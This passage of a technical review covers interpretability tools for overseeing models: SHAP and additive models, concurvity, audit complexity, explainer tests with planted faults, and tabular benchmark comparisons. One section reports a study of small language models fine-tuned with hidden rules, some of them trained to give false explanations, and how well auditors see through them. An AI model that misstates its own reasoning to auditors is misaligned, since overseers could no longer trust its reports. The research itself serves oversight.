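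Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this holds for any function. The Shapley value of feature i is

φi = fi + ½ Σ fij + ⅓ Σ fijk + ...

The sums run over all pairs, triples and larger groups that contain i, and SHAP divides each group's term equally among its members. The terms depend on how SHAP fills in unknown features. Bordt and von Luxburg show that these filling-in rules correspond one-to-one with ways of splitting the function into terms. Choosing a rule for SHAP is therefore the same kind of decision as choosing a form for a GA2M.

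SHAP recovers the curves of an additive model because the model has no interaction effects to divide among features. This holds even for strongly dependent features if SHAP fills in missing values without regard to the case's other values. If SHAP instead fills them in to match the features already revealed, the result requires independent features. Bordt and von Luxburg ran the usual approximate SHAP software on a fitted additive model, and the SHAP values for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

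By the same formula, a single SHAP value may come from a feature's own curve or from interactions, and the value alone is not enough to tell which. When a feature's SHAP values are plotted against the feature over many cases, interactions scatter the points above and below a curve. If every feature's SHAP values fall on a single curve, the model is additive on those cases, since the values sum to the output. An overseer could then replace the opaque model with the curves. Recovering the terms of a model with complicated interactions is much harder. On an artificial checkerboard function, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely, but doing the same for a seven-feature interaction would have needed a prohibitive number of samples.

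### Features that carry the same information

Purification settles how to divide an effect between curves and pairwise terms, but not how to divide it between two features that carry the same information. Suppose a hospital's data record one laboratory result twice, as x1 and x2. The models x1 + 0·x2 and 3·x1 − 2·x2 then give every patient in the data the same score. In the second model, the curve for x2 suggests that a high result protects patients, even though a high result raises the overall risk score. An overseer who deleted this curve would raise each score by exactly 2·x2, as expected from the curve, and so triple the effect of the laboratory result.

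Unlike the five forms of f, these two models are different functions that agree on the original data, so their accuracy on that data cannot reveal the difference. If the system that fills in x2 fails and records 0 for a patient whose true result is 1, one model gives a score of 1 and the other gives 3.

Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the existence of curves, not all zero, that add up to a constant on every case in the data. Adding any multiple of these curves to a fitted model and adjusting its constant leaves the fit unchanged. Because the curves can be nonlinear, checking the features for ordinary correlation can miss the problem. In one of the paper's examples, x1 is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero and x2 is its absolute value, so the two are uncorrelated. A neural additive model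 trained to predict x2 still used both features, and the two terms had a correlation of 0.92.

Siems and colleagues add a penalty to training, equal to the average absolute correlation between pairs of terms. In one example, it reduced the correlation to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. When they gave the model two identical features, the penalty pushed it to use only one, and which one it used varied. The resulting model is easier to read, but a flat curve for one feature does not show that the model ignores the information in that feature, since the other may supply it.

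Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that accuracy may not identify the right features. They simulated an outcome that depends directly on x1, x5 and x6, where x5 is a noisy function of x3. Neural additive models had an average test error of 0.528 with the correct three features and 0.539 with x3 in place of x5, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. In another example, Siems and colleagues' penalty made two terms less correlated but left them non-linearly related, so the separate effect of each feature was still unclear.

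Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several models that predict about equally well. The collinearity theorem rules out a faithful, stable and complete ranking of collinear features. Concurvity also affects the curves themselves, and different fitting algorithms can produce different curves from the same data. An expert who sees the alternatives can tell which parts of a curve the data support. To edit the deployed model, the overseer still has to work with that model's own curves and examine related features together.

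### Questions that remain hard

Even when the terms are settled, an auditor may want to know something that no single curve shows. Suppose a model approves a loan with a score 2.0 above the threshold. The auditor asks which features guarantee the approval, whatever values the others take. From each curve, the auditor finds how far the feature could lower this applicant's score:

| Feature | Largest possible fall |
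|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 |
| Existing debt | 1.2 |
| Age of account | 0.6 |
| Recent applications | 0.4 |

Recent applications and age of account can together lower the score by only 1.0. If existing debt can vary too, the score can fall by 2.2, which is enough to reverse the decision. Holding income and existing debt at their current values therefore guarantees approval, while holding any single feature does not. We can also use the same ranking, starting from the top, to find the fewest features that must change to reverse the decision. Here it takes two, income and existing debt, because changing income alone is not enough.

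This method works because the worst case for one feature does not depend on the others. It also requires finding the lowest point of each curve, which may be hard. *Additive Models Explained* works out which questions an algorithm can answer efficiently for different kinds of additive models. In the table below, "easy" means that an algorithm can answer the question in time polynomial in the size of the model. "Hard" means NP-hard or coNP-hard, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. "Counting-hard" means #P-hard, which is at least as difficult as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

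| Question | Any curves, features with a short list of values | Splines, features with many discrete values | Splines, continuous features | Neural networks or trees, many discrete values or continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of features that guarantees a decision | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Fewest features that must change to reverse a decision | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Can this feature ever change a decision? | Hard | Hard | Easy | Hard |
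| Share of possible cases that keep the decision when some features are fixed | Counting-hard | Counting-hard | Counting-hard | Counting-hard |
| SHAP values for the yes-or-no decision | Counting-hard | Counting-hard | Counting-hard | Counting-hard |
| SHAP values for the score | Easy | Easy | Easy | Counting-hard |

Seeing every term does not answer every audit question. Even for a scorecard, it is hard to determine whether a feature can ever change a decision. An item worth one point can reverse a decision only if the other items can add up to exactly one point below the threshold. With many items worth large and unequal numbers of points, finding such a combination is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. When the terms are spline curves over continuous features, the other terms can add up to any total between their lowest and highest, so those two extremes are enough to answer the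 question.

The two SHAP rows differ because of the threshold. A feature's effect on the score depends only on its own curve, but its effect on the decision also depends on whether the other terms have brought the case close to the threshold. The number of combinations to count can be enormous. When features have few possible values, rounding the model's points to low precision makes the count feasible.

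These results describe worst cases, and some are less restrictive than they look. A scorecard with small whole-number points has few possible totals, so a computer can list them all. An auditor who asks only about last year's applicants can delete the term and count how many decisions change. The last column also seems to overstate the difficulty for EBMs. If each tree splits on only one feature, that feature's curve is flat between neighbouring thresholds, so a computer can find its lowest point by checking each flat stretch once. *Additive Models Explained* notes that sorting feature values into bins, a common step in fitting additive models, moves a model into the easiest column for most questions.

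When each feature has a short list of possible values, three things are hard to compute for an ordinary neural network but easy for a neural additive model: the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction, the fewest feature changes that would alter it, and the SHAP values for the score. For continuous features, the paper finds that additivity helps only with finding the smallest guaranteeing set, which falls into a lower complexity class but is still hard.

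*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the remaining difficulty can be manageable. Its method bounds the lowest point of each curve with a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a range of inputs, and then ranks the features as in the loan example. The guarantee covers changes up to a fixed distance from the case. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, the guaranteeing sets had 5.6 features on average and took 318 seconds each to find.

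They also tried replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve. This took 7 seconds and produced sets of only 3.0 features, but the verifier confirmed 25% of them, and 31% on another credit dataset, because the curves had peaks and troughs between the sampled points. Searching for the smallest possible set leaves little margin for error, so missing a trough by even a small amount can invalidate the result. An auditor who reads a plot of a neural curve runs a similar risk, because the plot also connects sampled points.

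Interaction terms can make additive models harder to explain. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the smallest guaranteeing set can be as hard for an additive model with interactions as for an unrestricted neural network, even when the number of features per term has a fixed limit. The theorem doesn't specify that limit, so it remains open whether pairwise terms alone can make the problem this hard.

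This is harder because terms now share features. In the paper's example, two terms share x2. They are −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1, so the total is always 1. Adding each term's worst case gives −4, which can never happen. Refaeli and colleagues propose two solutions. One is to use this pessimistic calculation anyway, which never yields an insufficient set but may include more features than necessary. The other is to require the pairs to form small separate clusters, so that an algorithm can treat each cluster as a single term. On HELOC, the cluster method found sufficient sets with 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% for a standard search, but it took about 12 minutes per decision. Limiting which features may interact therefore makes a GA2M easier to audit as well as to read.

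### What single-feature terms cannot represent

All the guarantees for single-feature models require excluding interactions. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the resulting error. Suppose the true output is the product of several yes-or-no features, so it is 1 only when all of them are 1. When they are all 1, removing one or more features lowers the output by 1. An additive model predicts that removing a set of features lowers the output by the sum of their contributions. With two features, each contribution and their sum would all have to equal 1, which is impossible. The smallest possible total error across the three possible removals is 1.

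For more features, You et al. write the smallest possible total error as a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose solution also proves the lower bound. They prove a similar bound for adding features when the output is the sum of two overlapping products. They compute both bounds for up to 20 features and find that they grow roughly exponentially. Growth at this rate beyond 20 features is a conjecture.

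From this they conclude that per-feature models cannot handle high-dimensional data. The growth in the bounds is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the number of sets tested also doubles with each added feature. For a product of 20 features, their fitted curve gives a total error of about 185,000 over roughly a million sets, or 0.18 per set. For the sum of two products with 18 features, assigning every feature a contribution of zero gives a total error of only 128 over 262,144 sets, because the true output is nearly always zero. The bounds do prove that no sum of single-feature contributions can be right about every removal or addition, and they apply equally to post hoc attributions that give each feature one number.

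You et al. also prove that terms for groups of features remove the error. If the true function is a polynomial whose products involve m different groups of features, m group terms are enough. For the product of all the features, the only group contains every feature, so an overseer learns little from it.

Their own system, also called Sum-of-Parts, learns the groups for each input. One network selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of an image's patches or a text's tokens. A pretrained model scores each group with the rest of the input masked, another network assigns weights to the scores, and the system adds up the weighted scores. The result is an exact sum of group contributions, but the groups and weights depend on the whole input. Changing one patch can therefore alter every term, so an overseer cannot use the old terms to predict the new score as they could with fixed curves.

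## Tests where the right explanation is known

The theorems show which mistakes explainers can make, but not how often an overseer will encounter them. To find out, researchers build a model for which they already know the right explanation, run an explainer on it and grade the result. In some tests, the known explanation is how much each feature contributes to the model's score. In others, it is a planted fault, such as reliance on a hospital tag in X-rays, and the researchers check whether the explanation reveals it.

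### Additive models as an answer key

An additive model's terms are the true contributions of its features, so they can be used to check an explainer's output. Carmichael and Scheirer tested SHAP, LIME, SHAPR, MAPLE and partial dependence this way in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), and described the same experiments again in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023). SHAPR is a version of SHAP that fills in unknown features to match the known ones. MAPLE fits a local linear model, as LIME does, but uses a random forest to choose similar cases. Partial dependence is the model's average output when one feature stays at a given value.

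The explainers' outputs are in different units, so the researchers convert them first. SHAP measures each contribution relative to its average, so they add the average back. LIME and MAPLE return slopes, so the researchers multiply each slope by the feature's value.

These explainers give one number per feature, so a term that depends on several features has no single number to match. The MatchEffects algorithm links a term of the model to a number in the explanation whenever they share a feature, then compares the total of the terms with the total of the numbers in each linked group. Suppose a model has a term for x1, a term for x3 and a term for x2 and x3 together. MatchEffects compares the explainer's number for x1 with the x1 term, and the sum of the explainer's numbers for x2 and x3 with the sum of the other two terms.

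This test is lenient. In the earlier example f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, every term belongs to one group, so only their total matters. SHAP would get a perfect score because its values add up correctly, even though they do not predict the effect of changing either input. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the features on the two sides of each link overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. For SHAP, the overlap was 0.98 on a dataset of Boston house prices, but only 0.5 on images of digits, where every term used two pixels.

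The tests began with 2,000 randomly generated formulas, with 2 to 1,024 features and interactions among up to three of them. Every explainer's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. SHAP's explanations were closest to the correct ones. The inputs were independent of each other, which is rare in real data and made the formulas easier to explain.

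The comparison also leaves out formulas that an explainer could not handle because it tried invalid inputs or ran out of time or memory. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas, partial dependence 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. LIME failed on the more complicated large formulas, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as features were added.

The researchers then trained additive models on real data, some with spline curves and some with a small neural network for each term. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the true ones. The distance is 0 when the two sets are proportional, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exactly opposed.

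| Data | Terms | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Splines | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices | Neural networks | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS | Splines | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS | Neural networks | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| HELOC | Splines | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| HELOC | Neural networks | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
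| Digit images | Convolutional network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

Theory predicts SHAP's tiny errors on tabular data, since SHAP recovers the curves of an additive model and MatchEffects doesn't penalize the way SHAP divides interactions. SHAPR did worse, with errors of 0.111 and 0.209 on the house prices. This surprised Carmichael and Scheirer, but it fits Bordt and von Luxburg's result that filling in features to match the others recovers the curves only if the features are independent.

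Some of the other errors come from how a contribution is defined. At x = 2, for example, a term x² contributes 4. A perfect local linear fit has a slope of 4, and multiplying the slope by the feature's value gives 8. The test would count this as an error for LIME, even though the slope correctly predicts the effect of a small change. The partial dependence curve for a feature in an additive model has the right shape but includes the average of all the other terms. The papers correct SHAP for its zero point but describe no such correction for partial dependence.

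Other errors would mislead an overseer under any definition. One neural model of house prices had a term that depended on the proportion of Black residents in a town. SHAP traced the term's curve closely, LIME recovered little more than its average height, and MAPLE did not detect the effect. An auditor using MAPLE to check for racial discrimination would have missed this term.

Carmichael and Scheirer point out that this kind of test can expose a bad explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models. They also argue that an explainer that does poorly on additive models is unlikely to do better on ordinary neural networks, which have more interactions. SHAP does best on this test with models that an overseer could read without it.

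### Networks trained on a known formula

Researchers can test explainers on ordinary networks by generating the data from a formula and treating the formula as the correct explanation. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) did this with 20 features, only five or six of which affected the outcome. On a linear task, SHAP's ranking of the features correlated at 0.64 on average with the true ranking. This fell to 0.51 on a task with curved effects and 0.47 on one built from products of features. On the same three tasks, LIME's correlations were 0.70, 0.36 and 0.23. On the last task, SHAP gave 50% of its total attribution to features with no effect in the formula, and LIME gave them 63%.

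Some of that attribution may be correct. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training data whose labels contained random noise, so they had learned something besides the formula, possibly from the irrelevant features. If so, an explainer that attributes predictions to those features is describing the network accurately, and an overseer would want to know about it. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs every test twice to address this ambiguity, first with the formula itself as the model, so that any error must come from the explainer, and then with a model fitted to the formula's data.

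### Planted faults

Finding a fault differs from measuring contributions because the overseer may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for diagnosing arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

The researchers trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned to rely on the signal, they took images that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and measured how many the model then assigned to that class. They counted a model as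 faulty if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

Three measures compare the explanations:

- **Known signal.** The researchers give the faulty model an image containing the signal and compare the explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the signal. High similarity is good.
- **Cause for concern.** They compare the faulty and clean models' explanations of ordinary images. High similarity is bad, because someone who has only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
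- **False alarm.** They compare the two models' explanations of images containing the signal. High similarity is bad, because the clean model would also look faulty.

For saliency maps, the researchers used a standard index of visual similarity. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges across four methods on the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Tag | Blur |
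|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps did not pick out the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. They highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model ignored it. On tagged hand X-rays, the clean model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map for a faulty model. An overseer who sees a highlighted tag therefore still has to remove the tag and run the model again.

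The paper concludes from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal, but the scores only partly support this. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag. These scores indicate weak similarity, so the faulty model's maps did differ from the clean model's. But retraining alone can change a map considerably, and the engineer has no clean model for comparison. Nothing in a map of an untagged image would point to a tag.

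Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept-based explanations. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept defined by the user's example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, but it missed the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the joints of the hand, the scores for the faulty and clean models did not differ significantly. An automatic method that proposes image segments as concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of cases.

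Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's error for a given image. For a tagged image, the faulty model's top-ranked training images were more often tagged too, but an engineer would have to choose a tagged image and notice the pattern. One standard quality check, which measures how many of the top-ranked images belong to the correct class, even improved when the model was faulty, because the tag gave images in that class a shared feature.

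### Asking people to judge the models

In an accompanying experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The paper calls the participants practitioners, but only 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The median ratings were:

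| Shown with the predictions | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model, and only when warned. The explanations may still have helped a little. Among people who received no warning, those who saw an explanation gave the faulty model a 3 and those who did not gave it a 4, which the paper marks as a significant difference. But a one-point difference is hard to interpret, because people who received the warning but no explanation gave the faulty model a higher median rating than the clean one. A rating of 3 would also be unlikely to stop a deployment.

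### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable result by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. They planted a square, a stripe or random noise in simple computer-generated images of shapes, and trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models for each signal. They then trained the classifier to distinguish faulty models from clean ones using the explanations of 70 models of each type, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The explainer's score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5.

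Every explainer scored above 0.5 overall. On images of three-dimensional shapes, maps from integrated gradients scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The maps scored almost as high on images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it, although a person would see no obvious clue in those maps. On flat shapes, the maps scored 0.72 to 0.83 and influential training images scored 0.80 to 0.89. Methods that extract concepts scored lower, at 0.57 to 0.74 across both datasets.

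Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures for lacking a baseline. They built an ideal explainer, which always highlighted the right area, and a noise explainer, which produced pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal explainer scored 1.000 and the noise explainer scored 0.965. Their own score separated the two clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51.

The two papers are compatible because they test different readers. A person sees one model's explanations and has to notice something odd. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, each labelled faulty or clean, and could use differences too small or scattered for a person to notice. Its training also included the signal it later had to detect, so the signal was "unknown" only in that nobody pointed it out in the image. An overseer building such a detector would have to guess the fault and train many models with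 and without it. That might be worthwhile for common faults, such as scanner tags, but it would not help with a fault that nobody had imagined.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Both 2022 papers used image networks that are small by current standards, but later tests have kept the same basic design. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in the training images of one class and measured how much of the strongest attribution fell inside it. The proportion rose as the patch became more common in training, so the method could locate a visible signal that the researchers already knew about.

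*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut in 0% to 100% of training images and checked whether attributions to the real content of the image fell as the model relied more on the shortcut. On a dataset of faces, the attributions from one method, which fits a simpler concept-based model after training, moved in the wrong direction, with a correlation of −0.84. When every training image contained the shortcut, the classifier could no longer classify clean images, and the simpler model assigned arbitrarily large weights to the real concepts. The worst model would therefore have appeared to an overseer to rely most on real content.

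A planted signal is also a poor copy of a natural one. It usually sits in one place, matches one class almost perfectly and dominates the model's decision. A natural shortcut may be weak, mixed with useful information or one of several. It can go unnoticed for longer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that validation and test data often contain the same correlation as the training data, so the model's accuracy gives no reason to look for it. A model's owner can also deliberately make its post hoc attributions misleading.

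Some recent methods look for patterns across a whole dataset instead of having a person inspect one map at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each of three models and tests the rankings statistically. *UNMASK* (2026) screens suspected cues in text classifiers without using attributions. For example, a classifier of film reviews may have learned to associate a famous director's name with praise. The method checks whether the classifier labels negative reviews as positive more often when they mention the director than when they don't. This requires a suspected cue and enough examples in which the cue would lead to the wrong label.

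None of these experiments planted the same fault in an additive model and an explained neural network. Carmichael and Scheirer's spline models and networks had the same sets of terms, but no planted fault. The experiments with planted faults used images, for which a sum of single-pixel terms would be a poor model. A fair comparison would be to plant a misleading column in a hospital's records, train an EBM and a neural network on them, and ask auditors to look for it in either the EBM's curves or the network's SHAP plots.

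### Hidden rules in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) applied the known-answer design to language models. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as a user's trust score or whether logging is on. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. An automated auditor, built from larger language models, saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict the copy's decisions on 90 other cases. Sometimes the auditor also received the output of one explanation tool.

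A third of the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation and a third to give none. The table shows how many decisions the auditor predicted correctly:

| What the auditor received | No trained explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
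| Also gradients for each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Also relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

The model's own reasons were the most useful aid when true, but made the auditor slightly worse when false. Gradient methods helped whether or not the model was honest. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can label, and circuit tracing, which follows influence through the network, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores depended strongly on whether a field belonged to the hidden rule, while several other tools mainly reflected which field it was. Scores from sparse autoencoders were no better than chance at picking out the fields in the rule, so a more capable auditor would probably not have gained much from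 them.

A program with no access to the network's internals did nearly as well as the gradient methods. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and took a vote among them, which gave 77.1% accuracy for models without a trained explanation and 78.5% for those with a false one. The program had an advantage because it searched only for trees and the rule was a tree. The result still suggests that making better use of a model's observed decisions can help as much as looking inside it.

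The gradient methods were much better at showing which fields mattered than how those fields affected decisions. For models without a trained explanation, relevance patching raised the auditor's score for naming the right fields from 62 to 78 out of 100, but the auditor's accuracy in predicting new decisions rose by less than five points. The auditor still had to work out the thresholds, such as the trust score at which a decision changes. When the rule used four fields, the auditor predicted no more than 61% of decisions correctly with any method. The rules were artificial and the model was small, but Zhong and colleagues expect real audits to be harder because real models do not come with ten labelled fields.

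## Benchmark comparisons of accuracy

An additive model gives overseers terms they can read and edit, but it may predict less accurately than an opaque model. Rudin wrote that the difference is close to zero for structured data with meaningful features. Newer studies report anything from equal accuracy to a large gap, and much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the comparison.

### How comparisons mislead

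Tuning alone can decide the result of a benchmark comparison. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks models on 51 tabular datasets. Most models appear three times: with default settings, with the best of about 200 settings, and as an ensemble of several tuned versions. Ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning on about 10 datasets out of 11. A default random forest, which averages many decision trees, has 1,000 points.

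*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from around the end of October 2026. With default settings, the EBM has 1,192 points and LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, has 1,184. Tuning and ensembling add 63 points to the EBM and 227 to LightGBM. A comparison at default settings would therefore show the two models as about equal, even though LightGBM is clearly ahead once both are tuned and ensembled.

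Easy datasets also hide differences between models. Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, compared models on 1,000 random splits of each of six datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. On breast cancer data, an EBM without pairwise terms reached 0.991 and XGBoost 0.992, but even plain logistic regression reached 0.985. On German credit applications, the EBM reached 0.792 and XGBoost 0.815. Averaging the credit result with results from many datasets like the breast cancer one would make this larger gap almost invisible.

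Many popular datasets are unsuitable for other reasons. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. They rejected datasets that duplicated others, consisted of images converted into tables, involved predictions that nobody needs, or contained faulty data.

The right test cases also depend on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of fraud detection. An investigator searching past transactions can test a model on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens must test on transactions later than the training data. A random split would let the bank's model exploit patterns from the same period and look too accurate. Similarly, a model meant for new hospitals needs a test on hospitals absent from its training data.

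The same paper applies such splits to 142 datasets. Its comparison includes tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables, usually synthetic ones. They read the labelled rows of a new table and predict the other rows without further training. In June 2026 the open-source ones performed worse than boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on unseen groups and on very large tables. A newer model described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) performs as well as the best of these trees and networks on unseen groups and later periods, for tables of up to 100,000 rows. The 11 models in the original comparison do not include an EBM, so it is still unknown how an EBM would rank at an unfamiliar hospital.

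### Leakage in cardiovascular screening

Leakage occurs when a feature is a consequence of the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, studied models that use a US health survey to identify people who have had a heart attack. Published models of this kind often report an AUC of about 0.89. The researchers trained ten types of model on the answers of 442,067 people from 2022, 5.7% of whom reported a heart attack, and removed suspect features in steps:

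| Features available | EBM | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.8927 | 0.8905–0.8933 |
| Without a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, or a chest CT scan | 0.8430 | 0.8395–0.8440 |
| Also without a previous stroke | 0.8354 | 0.8309–0.8362 |
| As in the second row, but only questions asked in both 2022 and 2023 | 0.8411 | 0.8385–0.8423 |
| Only 15 facts that people can report without a clinician | 0.8225 | 0.8178–0.8225 |

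Removing the angina or coronary diagnosis and the CT scan lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly ten times the largest difference between models. Without those two features, the EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, an ordinary neural network 0.8432, the boosted-tree program CatBoost 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a shortfall of less than 0.005 as unimportant, and the EBM stayed within that margin of every other model.

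All ten models scored within 0.0045 of each other, however, even logistic regression, at 0.8405. An additive model loses little or no accuracy on this survey because a simple sum captures nearly all the patterns that improve the other models' predictions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how additive models perform on data with strong interactions. Because the outcome is a past heart attack, some of the remaining features, such as a person's general health, may still be partly consequences of it.

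The models differed much more in speed than in accuracy. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor. An overseer can therefore rescore a whole population after every trial edit to the EBM.

The audit also tested such edits. With one decision threshold for everyone, the EBM detected 75% of women's heart attacks and 89% of men's. Over several training runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other features carried much of the same information. Editing those terms and then shifting the constant separately for men and women reduced it to 1.0 point. But shifting a group's constant has the same effect on decisions as changing its threshold, and separate thresholds alone reduced the gap to 1.3 points for the EBM and 1.1 for XGBoost. The EBM's terms helped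 to show where the disparity came from but were not needed to correct it.

### The gap on broad benchmarks

TabArena covers more varied data than the survey. In the table below, a model's "reducible error" is the percentage by which its error would fall if it matched the best entry on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model from NVIDIA.

| Entry | Elo, all 51 datasets | Reducible error | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Reducible error |
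|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, default | 1,957 | 4.4% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 28.0% | 1,000 | 17.8% |

The EBM ranks 58th of 99 entries. By the Elo formula, LightGBM should beat it on about 71% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. Elo counts wins, so it can make a small but consistent advantage look large. The error columns give a better idea of how much less accurate the EBM is. As a rough guide, the averages over all datasets imply that where an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, LightGBM would have about 0.904 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.917.

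The EBM does worst in regression, where the model predicts a quantity. Its rating there is below that of LightGBM with default settings, at 1,233, though the confidence interval is wide because there are only 13 datasets.

Several organisers of TabArena disclose that they also developed models that compete on it. This is unlikely to explain the EBM's position, since the EBM's own developers supplied the settings to search when tuning it. The top of the leaderboard is still at least as hard to reach. By 16 November the official leaderboard had 109 entries, and *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI, 2026) reports that foundation models still led the tuned tree ensembles. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that even the smallest Kumo model is more than 300 points ahead of the best tuned trees and conventional neural networks.

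LightGBM can use any interaction it finds, yet it scores 547 points below Kumo-Tabular and only 156 above the EBM. Most of the EBM's 703-point gap to Kumo-Tabular, the top model, therefore reflects pretraining, which LightGBM also lacks. An overseer choosing a model today still has to consider the full gap, because the alternative to an EBM is now the foundation model.

Studies limited to classification tend to find a smaller loss of accuracy. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tuned six models separately within each training sample. On 24 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094, the EBM 0.9080 and XGBoost 0.9079. The EBM came first over all 40 datasets in the study, but only because of 16 artificial ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Kruschel and colleagues,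 in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive on 20 datasets with five opaque models, none of which was a tabular foundation model.

Dimitriadis and colleagues built CoGA2M to test how well spline curves could perform on TALENT, a suite of 300 datasets. The model gives each feature and each pair of features several splines, some coarse and some fine, and learns how to combine them. It ranked 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multi-class classification. The paper describes all three ranks as in the top third, although 11th of 29 is just outside it.

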